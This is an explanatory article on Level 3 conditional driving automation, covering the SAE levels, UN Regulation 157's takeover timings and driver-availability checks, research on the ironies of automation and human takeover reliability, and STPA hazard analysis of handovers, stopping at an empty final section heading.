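# The human driver as fallback in conditional driving automation

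## How conditional automation divides the driving between machine and human

In conditional driving automation, a car does all of its own driving on certain roads and in certain conditions, while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over on request. That person need not look at the road and may read or watch a film. SAE International, an engineering association, classes this as Level 3 on its scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW have all sold Level 3 systems (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, 2025).

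In a typical use, a commuter drives by hand onto a motorway and meets a traffic jam. Once the traffic has slowed enough, a display shows that the system is available, and she presses two buttons on the steering wheel to switch it on. She takes her hands and feet off the controls and reads the news on the car's central screen. The car creeps forward, stops, pulls away again and brakes for a van that pushes in ahead. After twenty minutes the jam clears. The system works only in slow, dense traffic, so a chime sounds, a picture of hands on a steering wheel lights up and the news disappears from the screen. She looks up, checks the cars around her, takes the wheel and drives on. If she had not reacted, the warning would have grown stronger, and after about ten seconds the car would have switched on its hazard lights and braked to a stop, perhaps in its lane.

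### Who does what at each level

The car performed the whole dynamic driving task between the button press and the commuter's hand on the wheel. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines this task as everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, braking and accelerating, watching for objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. It does not include choosing a destination. Because watching the road is part of the task, a car that steers and brakes by itself while a person keeps watch is doing only some of it.

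The slow motorway traffic was the system's operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. After the chime, the commuter performed the fallback. Whoever performs the fallback either carries on driving or brings the car to a stable stop. SAE International treats this as a separate function from driving because a machine that can drive cannot necessarily perform the fallback. The three levels that matter most here differ in who does each job.

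| | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | The person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Machine | Human | Human | Driver, supervising throughout |
| Level 3 | Machine | Machine | Human | Fallback-ready user |
| Level 4 | Machine | Machine | Machine | Passenger |

The levels rank automation by how much it relies on a human, not by how well it drives. A Level 4 shuttle may only drive slowly around a closed campus, while a Level 3 car may handle motorway traffic at 130 km/h. The shuttle has the higher level because nobody aboard has to be ready to take over. A level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip.

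The levels describe the roles that a design assigns to the human and the machine, whatever people do in practice. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. SAE International adds that testing cannot establish a feature's level. The manufacturer sets the level when it decides what the system will do and what it will tell the user to do. The 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy* rewords the short description of Level 3 as automated driving "with human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", and warns that the document is not a safety standard. A Level 3 label means that the car's design relies on a human, but it is not evidence that the human can do what the design expects.

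The fallback-ready user must be "receptive" but does not have to monitor anything. SAE International compares this to the way people notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without watching for it. The user must respond to a takeover request (which the standard calls a "request to intervene") and, even without a request, to an obvious fault in the vehicle. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the user should feel it and steer for the shoulder. The user is not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror.

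The comparison to a fire alarm describes how a driver notices the request to take over, but it fits less well with what the driver must do next. A person who hears a fire alarm only has to leave the building, while the driver has to work out where the surrounding cars are and then steer among them at speed. To allow time for this, SAE International's standard requires a Level 3 system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, but it doesn't specify an exact number.

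### The handover under UN Regulation 157

The numbers come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), which sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. These systems perform the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval body. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to it. UN Regulation No. 171 covers Level 2 systems, in which the driver supervises.

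An approved system can start only when the driver is belted in the seat, appears able to take over and deliberately switches it on. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The car must have passed its own fault check, and a recorder that logs each change of control must be running.

The United Nations text calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and classifies the events that lead to one by whether the system could have foreseen them. For a planned event, such as reaching the motorway exit on a planned route, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. The request must come as soon as the system detects an unplanned event, such as road works, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching ambulance or a load falling from a lorry. A fault that stops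 the system from meeting the regulation's requirements also triggers an immediate request. These requests all depend on the system recognising the event or fault.

Requests to take over are an ordinary part of using the system. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues list tunnels, merges, road works, poor weather and night-time among the conditions that fall outside the system's operational design domain and so end automated driving. A user who takes the same motorway to work every day should expect these requests regularly.

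Once a request begins, the sequence runs as follows.

1. At the start, the driver gets a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. Anything unrelated to driving on the car's own screens shuts off. The regulation has no such hold over a paperback or a phone in the user's hand.
2. The system goes on driving. It may slow down but may not stop the car unless the situation requires it.
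3. Within four seconds the warning must intensify. From then on it must include something the driver can feel, unless the car is already stationary.
4. Ten seconds after the start, at the earliest, the minimal risk manoeuvre may begin. The hazard lights come on and the car brakes to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop.

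The driver can take over at any point, including during the final braking. To do so, the driver must hold the wheel and either override the system by steering, braking or accelerating, or be confirmed as attentive by a sensor. Touching a pedal with no hand on the wheel triggers a request to take over but does not switch the system off. When the system switches off, the car must not automatically switch to a lesser form of continuous assistance, such as lane centring. The driver takes on the whole driving task at once, apart from emergency aids and, if the manufacturer chooses, steering help that fades out. If the car has had to stop itself, the driver cannot switch the system on again until the next engine start.

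The one exception to the ten seconds is a severe failure, such as one in the braking system. The car may then begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately, and the regulation allows for the system being unable to meet all its requirements.

### Checking that someone is there

The system has to monitor the driver while it drives, because a takeover request only works if someone can respond to it. It issues a request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. The United Nations regulation also requires the system to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds. These signs can include blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements and use of the driver's controls. If the system detects too few signs, it starts a warning, and if the driver does not respond suitably within 15 seconds,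 it must issue a takeover request.

If a user faints just after giving the last pair of signs, then on the slowest timetable the regulation permits, 30 seconds pass before the warning, another 15 before the request and at least 10 more before the car begins to stop. The machine keeps driving throughout, but it has no human fallback for at least 55 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h covers almost two kilometres.

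Availability is also a weaker condition than attention. When drivers take back control, the regulation counts them as attentive if they look mainly at the road ahead, look at the mirrors or turn their head towards the driving task. While the car drives itself, a user absorbed in a film can pass every availability check. The checks can establish that a person is present and awake, but not whether that person could drive well five seconds later.

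### What the ten seconds are for

A ten-second handover would be far too slow if the danger were a stationary lorry. At 60 km/h the system must be able to detect obstacles at least 46 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in under three seconds. At 130 km/h the minimum is 150 metres, which the car covers in just over four seconds, still too little time for a human to take over.

The regulation therefore assigns collision avoidance to the system. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and must avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, provided that car has not just cut in too close. When gentler braking (below 5 m/s²) can no longer prevent a crash, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary and in some cases a swerve. It may weaken or block a steering or pedal input from the driver that would itself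 cause a collision. It may also keep control until the danger has passed, and then it continues driving.

In Level 3 as the regulation conceives it, the user's job is to take over when the car nears the edge of its domain or develops a fault, and the machine keeps driving in the meantime. An important point in favour of this design is that it doesn't rely on the user for last-second rescues. It works less well when a fault impairs the sensors or brakes that the machine needs for its own emergency manoeuvre, or when the car reaches the edge of its domain without warning.

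### From 60 to 130 km/h

The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h, which in practice restricted them to traffic jams. In June 2022 the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted an amendment raising the limit to 130 km/h (*UN R157*, 2022, from the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs). The change took effect in January 2023. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the required sensor range increases with speed.

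The time allowed to the human did not change, so the distance did. A speed of 60 km/h is 16.7 metres per second, and 130 km/h is 36.1. If the car holds its speed until the minimal risk manoeuvre begins, and then brakes at a steady 4 m/s², the figures come out like this:

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled in 4 seconds, when the warning must have intensified | 67 m | 144 m |
| Travelled in 10 seconds, when the car may begin to stop itself | 167 m | 361 m |
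| Further distance needed to stop | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total from request to standstill | about 201 m | about 524 m |
| Minimum forward range of the sensors | 46 m | 150 m |

The car travels roughly twice as far in the ten seconds, and its braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed, rises nearly fivefold. The car may shorten both distances by slowing down during the request. Even so, a person who takes over at 130 km/h has to understand a much longer stretch of road in the same time, and a clumsy turn of the wheel does more harm.

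A car that stops in its lane in a jam joins a queue of other stopped cars, but on a free-flowing motorway it becomes an obstacle for traffic arriving at full speed. This is presumably why the amendment makes the ability to change lanes a condition. That ability does not guarantee a safe place to stop. The car must choose the stopping place that reduces risk most "under the given circumstances", which may still be its current lane if there is no hard shoulder or the next lane is full.

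### Two controllers, one behind the other

In dual-layer control, a machine drives and a human serves as the second controller. At Level 2, the human is supposed to watch all the time. At Level 3, the user may attend to something else entirely but is still the first fallback when the machine reaches its limits. Level 4 has no human layer because the machine provides its own fallback.

Regulation 157 also requires an automatic stop, but this does not make a car that meets it Level 4. SAE International explains that some Level 3 systems can bring the car to a safe stop in some circumstances, but they cannot guarantee it in every case within their domain, and the design still expects a person to respond. The availability checks show that the car depends on a person, with the automatic stop as a last resort, because a car approved under the regulation will not keep driving for long once it finds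 nobody fit to take over.

*How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?* (van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen, 2025) plots the driver's fitness to drive against the automation's. Both vary during a trip. Heavy rain can impair a sensor, and boredom or a text message can take a driver's mind off the road. The car is safe as long as at least one of the two is fit. Level 3 makes it more likely than chance alone would that both are unfit at once, because the automation requests a takeover when its own fitness is failing or about to fail, and the driver, with the carmaker's permission, has been doing something else.

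Defenders of the arrangement can reply that ten seconds is ample for most people in most traffic, and that a controlled stop covers the remaining cases. Both claims can be tested, and the regulation's choice of ten seconds doesn't settle either one. Hua and colleagues find no universally accepted threshold for a safe takeover time. The central question about Level 3 is whether a carmaker can let a person stop watching the road and still rely on that person to drive during the same journey.

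## Why a standby driver becomes less ready as the machine improves

The worry about standby drivers began in industrial control rooms, where computers had taken over the routine running of the plant and human operators stood by in case something went wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that this arrangement could make the problem of human error worse instead of removing it. A designer who thinks people are slow and unreliable, it pointed out, will automate as much as possible and leave those same people the hardest tasks, the ones the designer could not work out how to automate.

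She also described the difficulty as a paradox, because automation gives the operator a task "which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone already running the process. For the user of a Level 3 car, the remaining tasks include handling road works, missing lane markings and failing sensors. A person who had been driving for the past half hour would have some idea of the surrounding traffic and a feel for the road, but the fallback-ready user may have been reading a newspaper.

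Later researchers extended the argument into a feedback loop. People trust a more reliable machine more, so they pay less attention. Because they seldom have to take over, they get little practice, and the situations in which they still must take over tend to be difficult. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

### Trust and attention

A driver whose car has handled a hundred traffic jams without trouble has good reason to expect it to handle the next one. Researchers call the drop in checking that follows a long period without problems "complacency". It leads to misuse of automation, in which people rely on it where it cannot cope. In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse from disuse, in which people leave automation off although it would help. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink,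 2022) lists six pitfalls of automation: misuse, disuse, loss of awareness, deskilling, unbalanced workload and changes in behaviour.

Carmakers can't solve this by making drivers trust a Level 3 system less, because a driver who distrusts it will either switch it off or watch it constantly and gain nothing from it.

Citing vigilance studies that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement. One traditional way to make operators pay attention was to have them keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that monitoring had to be left to an automatic audible alarm, which raised the question of who would notice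 if the alarm stopped working.

De Winter and colleagues point to experiments and interviews in which automated driving improved people's situation awareness, which is their perception of what is around them, their understanding of it and their sense of what will happen next. This can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive, probably because automation frees visual and mental capacity that steering would otherwise take up. The effect therefore depends largely on how drivers use that capacity, and Level 3 allows them to watch a film instead of the road.

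People who have stopped following a process are slow to step back in. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in place of a human specialist, and then made the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people who make a choice themselves know more about the situation than people who review a program's choice. The amount of awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they kept. The experiment measured navigation decisions, so it supports this mechanism but doesn't show how many seconds a driver needs to take back the wheel.

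One proposed remedy was to give people a continuing share of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, explores intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. Level 3 instead makes an all-or-nothing split between human and machine.

Bainbridge had pointed out that an operator returning to manual control lacks a feel for what the process is doing. People who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel and to form predictions and plans, which took longer than reading the dials. A driver builds up similar knowledge, such as that the van behind has been following too closely or that the lorry ahead keeps drifting. A motorway is simpler than a chemical plant and most of it is visible through the windows, so a driver should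 need far less than 15 minutes. Still, under UN Regulation 157 the car may begin to stop itself ten seconds after the takeover request, and the driver learns none of this history from a chime and a picture of hands on a wheel.

### Practice and the cases that remain

Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, especially the judgement of how much to do and when, so an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. The equivalent in a car would be jerking the wheel and then overcorrecting. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

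Deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on automation, is the weakest part of the theory. De Winter and colleagues call experimental evidence for it scarce, and the existing evidence is correlational. A proper experiment would have to keep one group of people from using the automation for a long period while another group continued to use it. Older laboratory results are mixed. In a 1958 experiment by Ammons and colleagues, participants learned to keep a model plane level and pointing straight ahead despite disturbances. One to two years later, they did worse in their first 15 minutes than at the end of training. Other studies found that people generally retain this kind of continuous control well and forget step-by-step procedures sooner.

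If the same holds in cars, drivers will still be able to steer but may forget what a symbol means or how to switch the system off. Level 3 users also drive by hand on roads where the system does not work, which today is most of them. They mainly lose practice at taking over a moving car when they have not been following the traffic.

Bainbridge feared that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, contrast driving with aviation, which has put more resources into training and protocols for transferring control. Bainbridge's suggestions, a period of manual control in every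 shift or regular simulator sessions, suit a company with paid operators better than one that sells cars to the public. She also advised against staging extra computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer.

Improving the machine changes the mix of takeover requests as well as their number. Engineers will probably remove the common, well-understood causes first, leaving the unusual ones. Automation may also make a late handover harder by compensating for a developing fault until it no longer can, which would break Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems "should fail obviously". If a car steers against the pull of a softening tyre, for instance, the driver would take over a vehicle that no longer runs straight.

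In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley combined these points into the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to have the information they need and be able to take over. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society release about the paper, quotes her full wording. Complacency, excessive trust and boredom all get worse as the automation improves. The conundrum describes the direction of the effect but not its size, which determines whether better automation makes a car safer.

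### A model of the trade-off

Suppose that events needing the human occur at a rate of λ per hour of automated driving, and that the human fails to deal with each one with probability q. The rate of harm is then

R = λq

The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not describe any real car.

| | Events needing the human (λ) | Chance the human fails (q) | Harm (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1 per 100 hours | 1% | 1 per 10,000 hours |
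| Improved system | 1 per 1,000 hours | 5% | 1 per 20,000 hours |
| Improved system, break-even | 1 per 1,000 hours | 10% | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| Improved system, worse human | 1 per 1,000 hours | 20% | 1 per 5,000 hours |

In the second row each event is five times as dangerous as before, yet harm halves because events are ten times rarer. To get the general condition, write λ₁ and q₁ for the values before an improvement and λ₂ and q₂ for those after it. Harm grows only if λ₂q₂ is greater than λ₁q₁, which rearranges to

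q₂/q₁ > λ₁/λ₂

Harm grows only if the human's chance of failure, q, rises by a larger factor than the rate of events falls. Here the rate falls tenfold, so q would have to exceed 10%.

The same condition works for gradual improvement. If T is the average number of hours between events, then λ = 1/T and R = q/T. A small increase in T raises harm only if q grows by a larger percentage than T. Between the first two rows, q grows roughly as T to the power 0.7, which is less than 1, so harm falls. Endsley's conundrum requires only that this power be greater than zero, while the claim that better automation makes a car more dangerous requires it to be greater than 1.

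Because q cannot exceed 100%, harm cannot grow indefinitely. If the human in the improved system became completely useless, harm would rise to 1 per 1,000 hours, ten times the original rate. After that, the human could not get any worse, so each improvement in the machine would reduce harm proportionally. Harm would return to its original rate once events became as rare as 1 per 10,000 hours. Any range in which improvement increases harm therefore lies in the middle, where the machine still needs a human but the human has become unreliable.

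Part of a rise in q may come from a change in the mix of events rather than from drivers getting worse. Suppose there are ten events per 1,000 hours: nine easy ones, which the human fails 0.56% of the time, and one hard one, which the human fails 5% of the time. The average failure rate is about 1%. If engineers eliminate the nine easy events, λ falls tenfold and q rises to 5%, just as in the table, although the driver is as good as before. Removing events this way can only reduce harm. Harm grows only if drivers get worse at the remaining events, through lost attention or lost practice, by enough to outweigh the benefit of having fewer events.

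### Failures without a request

The model so far treats all events alike, but a system can also fail without detecting that it has failed, and then it gives no takeover request. Separating requests (r) from silent failures (s) gives

R = λᵣqᵣ + λₛqₛ

The driver is more likely to fail as a fallback when the automation fails without warning, because nothing directs their attention to the road. Merat and Louw describe a 2019 driving-simulator experiment that tested this kind of failure. In one drive, participants watched the road and read signs above it. In the other, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. With the extra task, they left their lane more often after the failure and took longer to regain control.

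The improved system's requests cause 5 harmful events per 100,000 hours. If the system also has 2 silent failures over the same period and the human misses half of them, the total is 6. If requests then become ten times rarer again while qᵣ doubles to 10%, requests cause only 1 harmful event per 100,000 hours. Silent failures still cause 1, which is now half the total. Further work on requests alone cannot bring the total below 1.

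A designer could also reduce requests by making the system less likely to issue one when it nears its limits. Some events that used to trigger a request would then become silent failures, and with these numbers the chance of harm in each would rise from 10% to 50%. A low number of requests could therefore mean either that the system is very capable or that it is poor at detecting problems. An automatic stop can reduce the harm from an unanswered request, but not from a failure that the system never detects.

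"Structural instability" is a fair name for the property of dual-layer control in which the human layer weakens because the machine layer gets stronger. The two layers are not independent, so an analyst cannot combine q measured in a car that requests a takeover every hour with the λ of a car that does so once a year. An improvement makes the car more dangerous only when q rises by a larger factor than λ falls. The term does not imply that a Level 3 car is more dangerous than the same person driving by hand, because that comparison also needs the crash rate of manual driving. Since R is a rate per hour, total harm can rise while R falls if people use the system for more hours because it works on more roads.

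### The lumberjack dispute

Researchers have tested part of the theory by comparing tasks with more and less automation. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) describes automation as helping while it works and doing harm when it fails, with more harm the greater the degree of automation. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist, and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

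Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the main evidence in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, with Linda Onnasch as lead author. DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises as a machine moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With a higher degree of automation, people and machine together performed better in routine conditions and the people had less work. When the automation failed, performance was worse and situation awareness was lower.

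Routine performance tended to improve as the degree of automation rose, with an average rank correlation of +0.51 (on a scale from −1 to +1) across 16 studies. Performance after a failure tended to worsen, with an average correlation of −0.34 across nine studies, five of which showed the decline. The decline was most likely when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing the action. A Level 3 system is well past that point, since it both chooses and carries out every manoeuvre.

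These results support the direction of the theory, but they cannot show whether the model's condition holds, because a rank correlation shows whether performance tends to fall as automation increases, but not by how much. The studies also varied how much the machine did, not how rarely it failed. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 changes how much the machine does, but improving an existing Level 3 system mostly makes it fail less often, so the 2014 figures are only indirect evidence about the effect of such improvements.

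Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, challenged the effect with a more realistic test. Licensed nuclear operators carried out procedures, automated to different degrees, in a full-scale control-room simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction, and neither workload nor performance after a failure changed detectably. In 2018, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over.

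Wickens and colleagues accepted that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, but they raised five objections to the nuclear experiment:

- The component that failed was a valve in the plant, while the automated procedure system kept working. An aid that works might well help people to deal with a broken valve.
- The awareness measure asked operators which readings were important, and did not ask for the current values.
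- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and the researchers gave this little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine and failure.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each point and kept their conclusion. To address the objection about numbers, they added data from two more test scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for complex work, which seems right.

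For cars, the objection about the valve matters most. When a Level 3 system reaches its limit, the user loses the automation itself. The nuclear crews kept theirs, so they were more like a driver whose tyre bursts while the car keeps steering. They were also trained teams, on duty and at their posts, so it is doubtful that their good performance would carry over to a commuter watching a film. The meta-analysis has a similar weakness, since most of its participants were students working on laboratory tasks, and neither side has data from motorways.

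### From a tired watcher to a user who need not watch

Much of the theory concerns people whose job is to monitor automation, as drivers do at Level 2. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, report an argument that automated driving has an "uncanny valley", where intermediate automation monitored by a human may be more hazardous than higher levels because people cannot stay vigilant for long. However, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on Level 2 as mixed, with some studies finding an unsuitable mental workload and others finding about the same workload as in manual driving.

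Level 3 largely avoids the vigilance decrement because a machine does the monitoring and sounds an alarm, which is what Bainbridge recommended for this problem. Defenders of Level 3 rightly point out that, unlike Level 2, it does not depend on a kind of sustained attention that people are known to be bad at.

The loss of situation awareness seen at Level 2 also occurs at Level 3, in a stronger form. Lu and colleagues classify driving by what people do, whatever their formal role, and rate the driver's monitoring from 0 (none) to 1 (full awareness of the road). A Level 2 driver and a Level 3 user who are both absorbed in their phones score near 0. Studies of inattentive Level 2 drivers therefore provide some evidence about Level 3 users. They provide much less about Level 3 systems, which must recognise their limits and keep driving while the user gets ready. Inattention may also last the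 whole journey at Level 3, where it is permitted, but only a few seconds at Level 2, where it breaches the driver's role.

Too much trust leads a Level 2 driver to watch the road too little. In a Level 3 car, it would affect how the user responds when the chime sounds. The user might finish a message first, for instance, assuming the car will handle the situation. Too much trust may also lead someone to go to sleep, which Level 3 does not allow. Boredom could be less of a problem at Level 3 than at Level 2, because a film may keep a user awake when a Level 2 driver with nothing to do would doze. Experiments on fatigue can test this possibility.

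Merat and Louw say that long periods of automation are also likely to cause loss of skill and drowsiness, and suggest that the human should have less authority to take control the longer the machine has been driving. But under UN Regulation 157, the user has the same right to take over after two hours as after five minutes.

How much practice a driver gets depends on the operational design domain. A traffic-jam system hands back control every time the queue clears, so its user takes over often, usually in easy conditions. A system that works at 130 km/h, in more weather and on more roads, needs fewer handovers, so its user may go for weeks without taking over and then have to do it at high speed. Under the model, the second system may still be safer, but a value of q measured on the first would be a poor estimate of q for the second.

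Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm is harder to answer at Level 3 than at Level 2. A Level 2 driver is at least supposed to be looking at the road when the system misreads a lane marking. Because a Level 3 user is allowed to look away, nobody is checking whether the system is reading the road correctly until the car does something a person can feel.

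## What can go wrong between two controllers of one car

A handover can fail even when the driver is alert and the machine is working correctly. The car can crash if each leaves the steering to the other, or if both steer at once. Finding these failures requires examining the driver and the machine as one system.

### Four kinds of transition

*A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) sorts changes of control by who starts them and who is driving afterwards.

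| Who starts it | Who drives afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Machine | A commuter in a traffic jam switches the system on |
| Driver | Driver | A user notices the car drifting and takes the wheel |
| Machine | Driver | The car requests a takeover at road works |
| Machine | Machine | The car takes control from a driver who is having a heart attack |

A transition of control is active if the party that starts it, human or system, ends up driving, and passive if the other party does. Passive transitions carry more risk because the party receiving control may be unprepared. The risk is small when a driver switches the system on, because she was watching the road until then and the system can refuse to start. A takeover request, however, gives control to someone who did not choose the moment and may not have looked at the traffic for half an hour. Lu and de Winter suggest that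 this danger may explain why most simulator experiments on transitions study takeover requests.

After a silent failure, only the driver can start the transition of control. In a minimal risk manoeuvre, the system keeps control because the driver has failed to take it, so no transition occurs.

Lu and de Winter also cite Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who argue that whoever starts a transition should know how well the other party can drive at that moment. In a Level 3 car, neither party has much of this information. The machine can detect a fastened belt and open eyes. The user can see from a display that the system is on, but usually not how close it is to its limits.

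### Losing track of who is driving

If a driver presses the buttons to start the system and picks up her phone without noticing that it has not started, nobody is driving. In an emergency, both can end up steering at once, as when a user looks up, sees a lorry and grabs the wheel while the system is already swerving. UN Regulation 157 allows the system to block a dangerous input, which helps if the system has interpreted the scene correctly. If it has not, the driver may lose the chance to correct it. People also don't readily give up control. De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment on automated emergency steering in which participants were often unwilling to let go of the wheel.

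The commuter with the phone has made a mode error, acting as though the car were in a mode it was not in. Such errors are older than automated driving. De Winter and colleagues list one among the causes of the 1967 *Torrey Canyon* oil spill, in which the ship's master found a lever in the wrong position. Mode errors are more likely when a machine has many modes and switches between them by itself.

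Mode confusion is a particular risk in a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3, because the two can feel the same to the driver. A driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 may stop watching the road when nothing else is monitoring it. The opposite mistake only makes the driver watch more than necessary. Regulation 157 reduces the risk by banning automatic switches from Level 3 to lane centring, but the driver can still turn lane centring on a moment later. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that researchers have observed mode confusion on real roads after Level 3 driving ended.

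Product names can add to the confusion. *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) compares the traffic-jam features of two Audi models. The Q7 could follow a line of cars around a stranded vehicle, but the Q2 could not. An owner who switched from the Q7 to the Q2 might expect the new car to do the same.

Two further failures concern timing. A takeover request may come too late because the system was slow to detect its own limit, or it may come in time but reach a driver who is awake and belted in but has a laptop on their knees and no idea what is in the next lane. Reducing one problem can worsen the other. A car that gives up control at the first touch of the wheel may hand over to a driver who has not yet understood the traffic, while a car that waits for better proof of readiness has to keep driving longer in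 conditions it may not be able to handle.

### Looking for hazards before a crash

Engineers look for such problems at the design stage through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. In one traditional method, fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event, such as the car leaving its lane, and work back to the component failures that could produce it. In another, failure modes and effects analysis, they start from each component and ask what would happen if it failed. Both methods trace harm to component failures, such as a broken sensor, so they are less suited to the case of the commuter with the phone, where nothing in the car is broken.

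*Application of systems theoretic process analysis to a lane keeping assist system* (Mahajan, Bradley and Pasricha, 2017) uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) because traditional methods were not designed to find hazards that arise from interactions. STPA, a newer method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a loss of control, which can occur even when every component works as intended (*Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving*, 2019).

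The method has four steps, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) takes from the STPA handbook. A simplified analysis of a Level 3 lane-keeping system could run as follows.

1. **Define the purpose.** The analyst names the loss to prevent, here a collision, and a hazard that could lead to it, here the car leaving its lane. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) used the same hazard in its analysis of openpilot, a driver-assistance system whose code is public.
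2. **Draw the control structure.** The machine sends steering commands to the car and receives camera images. The driver can also steer, and receives the view through the windscreen, the feel of the wheel and the displays. The machine sends takeover requests to the driver, while sensors tell the machine whether the driver is holding the wheel and looking ahead.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes one action, such as "the machine steers to follow the lane", and asks whether it could cause the hazard in any of four ways: if the machine does not do it, if it does it when it should not, if it does it too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or continues too long. Stopping too soon gives this result: *the machine stops steering in a bend before the driver has begun to steer*.
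4. **Find out how it could happen.** A chime sounds. The user puts her hands on the wheel and looks ahead to see what is wrong. A sensor classes her as attentive, so the system switches off. She thinks the car is still steering, and it runs wide in the bend.

In this scenario the camera, sensor and software all worked as designed and the user responded promptly, so the fault lies in the rule for ending the handover. An analyst would then write a constraint to prevent it, such as requiring the machine to keep steering until the driver's steering is holding the lane. This constraint is hard to apply on a straight road, where good steering and no steering look much the same for several seconds.

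*Hazard analysis of an Automated Lane Keeping System using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2025), by Elizebeth, Khastgir and Jennings, identified 87 potential unsafe control actions, according to Bazilinskyy and colleagues. The causes included software faults, sensor limits and errors in how drivers and the system interact, such as drivers relying on it too much.

The number 87 is a poor measure of how dangerous the system is. It counts the ways control could become unsafe without giving their probabilities, and an analyst who divides the control actions more finely will find more. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) lists 27 for a fully automated car, but this does not mean that car is three times as safe. Such a list is useful because engineers can write a constraint and a test for each entry.

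STPA can be used alongside the older methods. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, combined it with two of them to study automated lane centring and derived five vehicle-level safety goals. The driver remains the hardest part of the control diagram to represent. Monkhouse and Ward (2024) argue in *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* that the diagram has to represent the driver differently once human and machine share both the supervision and the detailed control of the car.

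### Simulating a late handover

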